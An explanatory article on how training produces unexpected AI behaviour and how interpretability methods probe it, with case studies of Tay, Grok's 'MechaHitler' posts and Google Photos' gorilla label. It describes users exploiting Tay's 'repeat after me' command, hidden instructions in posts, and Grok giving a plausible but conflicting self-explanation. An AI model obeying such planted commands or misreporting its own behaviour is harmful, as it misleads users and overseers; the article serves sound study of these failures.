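# Why AI systems make unexpected decisions and how explanation methods try to reveal their reasoning

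## Why trained models surprise their makers and what an explanation is

An unexpected decision is an output or action that an AI system's makers neither intended nor predicted. In 2015 Google Photos labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and in 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages within a day of its release. Nobody had programmed either behaviour. Researchers use explanation methods to find out why a system produced such an output, and the study of these methods is called interpretability or explainable AI. Both the surprises and the difficulty of explaining them come from the way people build these systems.

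### How training works

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a person wrote. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers use an automatic procedure called training to set them. Training needs a set of examples, a measure of error, and a way to adjust the parameters to reduce that error.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat as w times its floor area, with w as the only parameter. The first example is a 50-square-metre flat that sold for 200,000 euros. If w starts at 3,000, the model predicts 150,000 and misses by 50,000. With w at 3,100 it would miss by 45,000, so the training procedure raises w a little and moves on to the next sale. After thousands of sales, w settles near the value with the smallest overall error. Each step replaces w with w − η · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how steeply the error rises as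 w increases, and η sets the size of the step. Training a large model adjusts billions of parameters at once in the same way.

No one typed in a price per square metre. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same situation for current AI, in which developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

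Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a parameter called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training determines what each layer detects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network for images, in which the first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

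A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change from one input to the next. Researchers with access to a model can record all of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation. This is partly because a network spreads a concept over many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

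A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Its parameters start out random. It makes trillions of predictions on an enormous body of text, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. A second stage, post-training, turns the result into a usable product, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can make such a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and letting it act over many steps.

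### Where the surprises come from

Training adjusts a model's parameters to give a low error on the examples. Many different rules may do that, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model will learn the one its developers intended.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy task. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position and had learned nothing useful about shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller.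 Shape, position and pixel count all give the right answers on a test set arranged like the training set, so a high score on that test could not show which one the network was using.

Position in this example is a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. An invented example from working life would be a model that favours job applications in a certain typeface, because most of last year's successful applicants happened to use the same template. Real cases are common. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists many, among them *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024)

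In one example, a model at a sheet-metal factory judged product quality by production speed, although quality depended on the forces on the metal. Larger datasets do not reliably fix this problem because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, they have systematic biases too. For example, even in a very large collection of cow photographs, most will show grass.

Other surprises come from what the data lacks. A plant-identification app trained without winter photographs may report that a leafless oak is dead. A model can also receive inputs unlike its training data because the world has changed or because someone has put it to a new use. For example, a supermarket's forecasting model trained on years of ordinary summers might order extra ice cream in the week of a flood. These sources of surprise overlap. The star-and-moon network relied on a spurious cue, which was possible only because its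 training set lacked a star at the top left.

Sometimes the problem is the measure of error used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model trained to predict the next word when its developers want accurate and helpful answers. These two aims only partly overlap. A hypothetical customer-service bot rewarded for keeping follow-up questions rare could learn to write answers so tiresome that customers give up.

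Instructions and users can push a system further from the behavior its makers expect. For example, a shop's chatbot instructed to keep customers happy might confirm a refund policy that does not exist. Some users do this deliberately with jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes as prompts designed to get around a model's safety guardrails and obtain outputs its developer did not intend.

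### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output, or of how it behaves in general, but *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, uses the word only for accounts of single predictions. The chapter also defines interpretability in two ways, as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision and as how consistently a person can predict the model's result. A person may be able to do one without the other. For example, a clerk who has watched a loan model for years may predict its refusals well without knowing what causes them.

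An account of a model's overall behaviour can also fail to explain a single decision. A lender may find that postcode hardly affects its model's decisions on average, even though it changed the outcome for one applicant. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem inside neural networks, where a description of the components that perform a task can fit the average over many inputs but fit individual ones poorly.

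Some models are interpretable by design, meaning people can see from their structure how they reach an output. The usual example is a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. For other models, people need post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. *Methods Overview*, another chapter by Molnar, describes a simple method of this kind. The investigator shuffles the values of one feature (a piece of the input, such as a patient's age) among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. This works on any model because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

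Some models are more interpretable by design than others. A person can read a formula with hundreds of terms only piece by piece, and Molnar would call only the simplest models entirely interpretable. Several models also often predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so a readable model does not establish how the world works.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge would be relying on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

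People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people already understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

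One better test, called erasure, involves deleting the words that the explanation ranks as most important and checking whether the output changes. No such test is conclusive. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be perfectly faithful, since a simplified account must lose information, and propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given use. That seems the sensible standard, although someone must still decide how much faithfulness each use requires.

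### Where an investigator can look

The easiest way to start is to change the input and compare the outputs. An investigator can remove a word, cover part of a picture or change an applicant's income without access to the model's interior. This can show that a feature matters, but not necessarily how the model uses it.

The training data may show where a rule came from. Investigators can search it for spurious cues and gaps, or estimate how much a particular example influenced a particular prediction. Outsiders often cannot do either, because companies usually disclose little about their training data.

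Studying a model's activations brings researchers closer to its computation. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is about sport.

A person can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought. Both methods take little effort and are easy to follow, but *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training methods favour self-explanations that sound right over ones that are faithful. The written reasoning may also be growing less complete. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

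### Testing a suspected cause

Suppose an investigator finds a pattern in a language model's activations that accurately predicts when the model will refuse a request. The pattern may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may have detected something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that separately produces both the pattern and the refusal. More recordings of the same kind will not show which is true. To find out, the investigator has to change the pattern directly, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model refuses more or less often.

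*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the difference between observing a model's activations and setting them. In the paper's notation, p(y | h) is the probability of a refusal, y, when the activations h happen to have a certain value, and p(y | do(h := h̃)) is the probability of a refusal when an experimenter has forced the activations to take the value h̃. If the activations and refusal are related only because a hidden common cause affects both, only p(y | h) will differ from the model's overall refusal rate.

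Anthropic ran this sort of intervention on a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the activations that corresponded to Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer. The researchers in the star-and-moon experiment applied the same logic to the input by changing the positions of the shapes.

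Without such a test, researchers can easily find things that are not there. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommend treating its results as hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity using the standard statistics of the time. The paper collects similar results from AI, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random.

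Causal analyses are on that list too, so an intervention gives stronger evidence but not proof. Quanta Magazine describes cases of self-repair, in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. A part can therefore matter even when removing it changes nothing. Joshi and colleagues point out that a positive result holds for the conditions tested, and does not show that the experimenters have found the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new prompts. Explaining a single incident is even harder, because it requires working out whether a change would have altered the outcome in that particular case.

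*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that an interpretation need not pass causal tests if it correctly predicts how a model will respond to new inputs, and notes that other sciences often rely on correlations. For some purposes this is right. An alarm that goes off whenever a model's activations resemble those seen during deception is useful even if nobody knows which of them cause the deception. But someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know the cause, since suppressing a by-product would leave the deception in place.

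The most ambitious aim is to find the root cause, the condition in the data, training, instructions or surroundings without which the behaviour would not have occurred. If investigators suspect the data, the direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. Researchers have done this for some dangerous capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so investigators usually have to test their suspicions on smaller models or by briefly training an existing one further.

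## The Tay chatbot in 2016 and Grok in 2025

Sometimes investigators can find the cause of an unexpected decision without retraining the model or recording its activations. Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025 both posted antisemitic messages on Twitter, now called X. Microsoft blamed hostile users, xAI blamed old instructions that had reached Grok by mistake, and neither company blamed the model.

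### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It gave the bot the persona of a 19-year-old American and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. A similar Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users in China. Microsoft explained in its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), that it had expected Tay to improve by talking to many people and so saw Twitter as the logical place to launch it.

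Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 someone opened a thread about Tay on a board of the website 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. Members spent hours baiting the bot, with little success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board.

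Tay was soon praising Hitler and abusing Jews and feminists. Microsoft deleted some of the tweets and then took the bot offline. Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

Microsoft apologised on 25 March. It said a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, it said, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The BBC's Dave Lee (2016) reported in *Tay* that the company did not say what the vulnerability was. Five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online. *AI & Trust*, a case study from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, reports that Tay tweeted about drugs and then got stuck in a loop, and Microsoft took it down again.

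### How Tay came to post what it did

Press reports at the time tended to mix three mechanisms together. CNN, for example, reported that Tay repeated text on command, that it picked up new language from the people it talked to, and that users tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements.

Each of these should leave different evidence. If Tay was repeating on command, the command will be in the thread just above the offensive tweet. If it had learned the language, the same phrases should appear later in conversations with people who had not used them. If it was agreeing with a leading prompt, the idea will be in the prompt, and a copy of Tay with no record of the day's conversations should answer similarly.

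There is good evidence that Tay was repeating what users told it to say. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, examined tens of thousands of Tay's messages and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. Attackers would then take a screenshot of only Tay's reply, so that it seemed to be speaking for itself. The Verge, in an article that Zeus News reproduced, also searched the tweets and reached the milder conclusion that many of the nastiest were copies but some odd ones were unprompted.

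The evidence that Tay learned to be racist is much weaker, although most people remember it that way. Microsoft certainly meant Tay to learn. Walker (2016), writing in Reason, quoted one of its developers on how talking to Tay made it smarter. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the case as data poisoning. In its account, attackers used the repeat command to fill Tay's training data with racist language, and the bot then learned to produce more of it. Thomas first wrote the same thing but withdrew it within hours, after he looked for later uses of the dictated text and found none.

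His search covered public tweets, and he had no access to Tay's code, so he could not rule out that Tay had learned from users. Chatbots do sometimes learn this way. Thomas quotes a developer whose bot turned racist a day or two after launch, and who used the logs to trace the change to one abusive user. Microsoft did not publish anything comparable for Tay.

Agreement with leading prompts is even harder to identify. In the Ethics Unwrapped example, a user suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted this as fact. Tay could have been agreeing with the user, but it would have posted the same thing if it had just learned the claim.

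A few tweets fit none of the three. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, the inventor of atheism. Thomas accepted that nobody had dictated this and attributed it to clumsy sentence-building from a large body of text. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the reporter mentioned two pop singers to Tay and got back a remark about rape. Such replies most likely came from the material Tay had before launch, which Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered.

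Microsoft never said whether the "vulnerability" was the repeat command, Tay's learning from conversations, or both. Thomas guessed that the command was a hand-written rule left over from an older open-source chatbot library. If he was right, Tay's most notorious tweets came from that rule and had little to do with training.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which by 2025 also owned X. Users tag @grok in a post and it replies in public. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the chatbot appeared to stop answering in text that afternoon and for a while produced only images.

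According to PolitiFact, Grok generated its own explanation the same day, citing an error from "an earlier model iteration". This explanation conflicts with what xAI said later that week, although it sounds reasonable.

xAI traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to its statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update, which was live for 16 hours, changed code that ran before the bot and added outdated instructions to what Grok received. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause. Developers normally give a chatbot's model a system prompt, a block of instructions it receives with each user message. Changing this prompt can affect every answer without changing the model's parameters.

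xAI listed eleven added instructions and blamed three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

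### Removing instructions one at a time

xAI found the three lines through what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. Applied to a prompt, it works like this:

1. Collect the posts that drew hateful replies, and keep the model and its settings fixed.
2. Run each post many times with the full prompt and count the hateful replies. One run is not enough, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.
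3. Delete one instruction, run the same posts again and count again.
4. Put the instruction back and repeat with the next one.
5. Compare the counts. If hateful replies become much rarer without a certain instruction, it probably contributed to them.

xAI did not publish its counts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) contains a small worked example, in which researchers gave a model a word problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. They removed one part of the prompt at a time and took five answers each time.

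| Part removed | Five answers | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | |
| Puzzle size and working rates | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Instruction to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to report a smaller number than calculated | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The figures needed for the calculation seem to matter little here, because without them the model still gave a small number of hours, usually the same answer. The instruction to report a smaller number also seems to have no effect, except that when the unit conversion was removed, one of the five answers followed it and gave 30 instead of 60. An instruction can affect answers only in certain settings, so a line telling Grok to reflect the tone of a thread might be harmless until the thread becomes hostile.

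Five runs are also far too few for rare behaviour. If a prompt produces a hateful reply once in 100 runs, five runs will miss it about 95% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can avoid the wait by measuring how likely the model was to write a particular reply. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives the formula for this version, called leave-one-out attribution:

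s = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, τ) − (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, τ without c)

The reply is y, its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) is n, and yₜ is the token at position t. The symbol τ stands for everything the model received before replying, and c is the part of τ suspected of causing the reply. The score s is the average drop in log-probability per token when c is removed. If c were an instruction, and each token of a hateful reply had a probability of 0.5 with it and 0.25 without it, s would be log 2, or about 0.69.

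Neither version works well when instructions overlap. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model written profiles of people's behaviour. In 16 cases where the profile seemed to have helped a great deal, they replaced the sentence that looked most responsible with neutral filler. The quality score fell by more than one point in only two cases, and in 11 it moved by less than half a point. Other sentences in the profile probably reinforced the same pattern, though some of the variation was noise from rerunning the model. Grok's added instructions also overlapped. Besides the line about political correctness, they included one to be "maximally based" (internet slang for being boldly unconcerned with others' approval) and another not to defer to mainstream media. Deleting lines one at a time could have made any of these look less important than it was, so an investigator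 would want to delete them in groups as well.

### Whether the users or the prompt are explanation enough

Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please its users. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reported that the historian Angus Johnston called this "easily falsified". In one of the most widely shared threads, Grok made the first bigoted remark and kept going while several users objected. The instruction to reflect a thread's tone does not explain that behavior, but the instruction not to fear offending people might. This evidence is uncertain because users can hide instructions in posts to Grok that a screenshot would not show.

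The timing also raises doubts about xAI's account. NPR linked the behaviour to an update over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, before the faulty update. The Decoder, reporting on tests by the New York Times, also dates an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers to 6 July. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions, but it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. Prompts can evidently change a model's answers considerably, but its training limits how far.

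In *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI's full statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that the line about political incorrectness could have caused this alone. He was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar, and he suspected fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Training on some narrow kinds of harmful data can make a model hostile in general. But he also passed on reports that the private version of Grok was behaving normally. This favours xAI's explanation, because bad training should have affected both versions if they ran on the same model.

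The instructions and the model's training probably both mattered. xAI said that after deleting the instructions, it reran simulated versions of the threads to confirm that the problem was gone, which is decent evidence that the instructions were necessary. This does not explain why a request to be blunt and engaging led this model to praise Hitler. To find out, someone would have to examine the training data or the model's activations, and xAI has disclosed little about how it trained Grok.

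Blaming the users is incomplete in the same way. Without the crowd from 4chan, most of Tay's worst tweets would not exist, and XiaoIce had run in China without similar trouble. But in Thomas's timeline, the crowd had little success for nearly six hours, until someone found the repeat command. Both the crowd and the command count as root causes, since removing either would have prevented most of the damage, but Microsoft could remove only the command. Which cause people name can also matter in court. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has sued a man over illegal images he allegedly made with Grok, while other plaintiffs are suing xAI on the theory that the company is responsible.

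Both companies based their explanations on logs and on knowledge of how they had built the product, without needing to look inside the models. This makes their accounts difficult to check. Outsiders could find Tay's repeat command because the threads were public. They had less chance with Grok, because while people argued about a line in the system prompts xAI had published, the live bot was also receiving other instructions.

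### What the makers could have foreseen

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that any software that keeps learning from the public has a weakness like Tay's. Its developers may be unable to predict what it will do, but they can predict that it will do something they did not plan. The three authors had warned in 2008 that such ignorance is no excuse. They say people at Microsoft should at least have monitored Tay during its first 24 hours and blocked offensive tweets before they appeared.

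Their argument depends on Tay having learned from its users, which is poorly documented. The repeat command is a simpler reason to fault Microsoft. Even without a theory of how software learns, it was predictable that strangers on Twitter would misuse a bot that repeated anything, and Thomas blamed bad quality control. Microsoft had taken some precautions. It had run user studies and written prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold, but those replies were little use against a command that copied any text.

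xAI had more warning. In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. This time, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised checks to stop anyone changing the prompt without review.

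After the July posts, a congressional task force asked xAI what those checks had been and whether its tests before the July update had shown any warning signs (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The questions are fair, because xAI could have known by then, without predicting "MechaHitler" specifically, that a few stray lines in Grok's prompt could cause a public scandal. xAI said that it normally tests the whole bot before releasing a change, but its statement did not explain how this one got through.

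## The Google Photos labelling error of 2015

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, opened a link to pictures that a friend had posted to Google Photos. The service automatically sorted pictures into folders such as "dogs" and "birthday party". It had put photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, in a folder called "gorillas". Neither hostile users nor a stray instruction caused the error. The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021) puts the number of mislabelled photos at 80.

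Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter on 28 June. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within about two hours and asked permission to examine Alciné's account data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Two photos still came up under the label "gorilla" after Google's first attempt at a fix, as Alciné told Zunger in a tweet reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*. Google then stopped applying that label to anything.

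In a brief explanation on Twitter, Zunger said that image recognition had trouble with obscured faces and with different skin tones and lighting, and that Google Photos had once tagged people of all races as dogs for similar reasons (The Guardian Nigeria, 2015). He also promised "better recognition of dark skinned faces", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Google never published an analysis of the error's cause.

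### What the block hid

To test whether Google had fixed the underlying problem, reporters for WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) uploaded 40,000 images, including many of animals. The service found pandas and poodles easily but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons and orangutans, and it could find capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey".

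The last result shows that Google Photos was blocking a list of words, because a model that could not recognise capuchins would have failed with either wording. A Google spokesperson confirmed this. WIRED also uploaded more than 10,000 images used in facial-recognition research. A search for "African american" returned a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men.

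Five years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) described a smaller test of four companies' photo apps, using 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so Google had apparently widened the block. Apple's app behaved much the same way, and found "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft's app found no animals, while Amazon's returned many kinds of primates in a search for gorillas.

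The reporters also showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate tool that identifies what is in a photo. Lens did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas, so Google could evidently recognise gorillas by then. The block kept outsiders from finding out whether it could do so without ever mislabelling a person. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed with removing the label, at least for a while, because few people need to find gorillas.

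Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since 2023. Google has meanwhile added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini models. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that it struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, which could be due to a block or poor search. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user's finding that "cannabis" returned nothing while "hemp" worked, even in the older search. If that is right, Google Photos still filters some searches by word, but it is unclear whether "gorilla" is one of those words.

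### Three proposed causes

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the training data had too few photos of Black people and that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before launch. Zunger cited poor lighting and obscured faces.

These causes would have produced different errors. If the main problem was the training data, the model should have mislabelled dark-skinned people even in clear, bright photographs. If it was exposure, the model should have labelled the same person a gorilla in a dim photograph and a person in a well-exposed one, and it should also have mislabelled some light-skinned people in dim photographs.

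Alciné tweeted that the error affected only the photos he had with this particular friend. He is Black himself, so if a general shortage of Black faces in the training data were the only cause, his other pictures should have been mislabelled as well. Something about that group of photos must also have mattered, perhaps the light, the angle or the friend's appearance. The two causes could easily have worked together, because a training set with few dark-skinned faces has even fewer that are badly lit.

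Image models mistake all kinds of people for animals, as Zunger's comment about dogs illustrates. Kayser-Bril found the same with Apple's labels in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. A Berlin lawyer's iPhone had labelled pictures of Black people "Animal", but a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said her iPhone had done the same with pictures of her children. A few examples therefore cannot establish that a model makes the error more often with Black people, which would require counting how often it happens in each group.

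The lack of testing explains why Google released the model in that state, but not why the model confused people with gorillas. Still, it may be the cause Google could most easily have removed. Years later, according to The New York Times, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the problem before customers had the product.

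### Testing by group

To test by group, an investigator labels each test picture with the group of the person in it and calculates the error rate for each group separately. An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a smaller group. Suppose a test set has 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned faces, and a model gets 1% of the lighter-skinned faces and 30% of the darker-skinned faces wrong. It makes 39 errors in 1,000, so its developers would report an accuracy of 96.1%.

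Real test sets were about this unbalanced. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found in *Gender Shades* that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two standard sets of faces. They built a more balanced set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and graded each face on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use. They then used the portraits to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

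The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Measuring errors by skin tone or gender alone would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 follow-up audit found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at all three companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The companies could evidently reduce the gap quickly once someone had published measurements of it.

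Neither audit established why the gap existed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) attributes it to unbalanced training data and to how companies evaluated their products. That is likely, but Buolamwini and Gebru had measured the make-up of public test sets and could not inspect the companies' training data.

Such a test would probably have caught the Google Photos error if it had covered enough people. The errors were clustered, with about 80 in one folder. Errors scattered at random among billions of photos, which Mitchell calls "the poisoned needle in a haystack", are very hard to find in advance. When errors cluster, testing ten photos from each of a hundred people is much more useful than testing a thousand from one person, which fits the former employees' complaint that too few colleagues had tried the feature.

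### People under animal labels in CLIP

OpenAI tested CLIP, an image model it released in 2021, for this mistake and compared the results across groups of people. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, which are trained to produce similar outputs when a picture and a caption belong together. To sort pictures, a user writes any list of labels, and CLIP picks the label that best matches each picture.

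Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, gave it 10,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race. The labels included 14 combinations of race and gender, such as a user might reasonably choose. The researchers added "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", along with "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9% of the people under one of the animal labels. The percentages by race, which also appear in OpenAI's main paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), were very uneven:

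| Labels | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 14.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Crime | 16.4 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 10.8 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

CLIP was most likely to give an animal label to Black people, but it was more likely to give a crime label to White and Indian people than to Black people. The two rows are not independent because each picture gets only one label, so a face labelled "gorilla" cannot also be labelled "thief".

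CLIP also gave these labels to many young people, so the researchers added the label "child". The share of 10- to 19-year-olds given an animal or crime label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. For people in their fifties, it hardly changed, from 19.1% to 18.6%. Since the model and the pictures were the same in both runs, CLIP had apparently given many of the teenagers animal or crime labels because no other label on the list suited them better.

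Results also depend on the version of the model. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) reports a similar test on a smaller CLIP model, which put 0.2% of Black faces under an animal label, compared with 14.4% in OpenAI's test. Neither figure is the rate for CLIP in general.

The list of labels is therefore one possible cause of the Google Photos error. Perhaps the photos matched "gorilla" only slightly better than some label for people, or perhaps the list had no suitable label for what they showed. Google has not published the list or the scores. Deleting "gorilla" stops that label from appearing, but it doesn't change how the model matches pictures to the remaining labels, and the next-best label might be "animal".

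### What later audits add

Recent work has strengthened the case for training data as a cause, at least for models like CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. People who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each gender appeared with certain words in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on it.

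This is a correlation, and it concerns gender, so it does not establish why an image model would confuse a Black person with a gorilla. It also gives little support to the idea that more data will solve the problem. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies in which a collection of two billion images led to more bias than one of 400 million.

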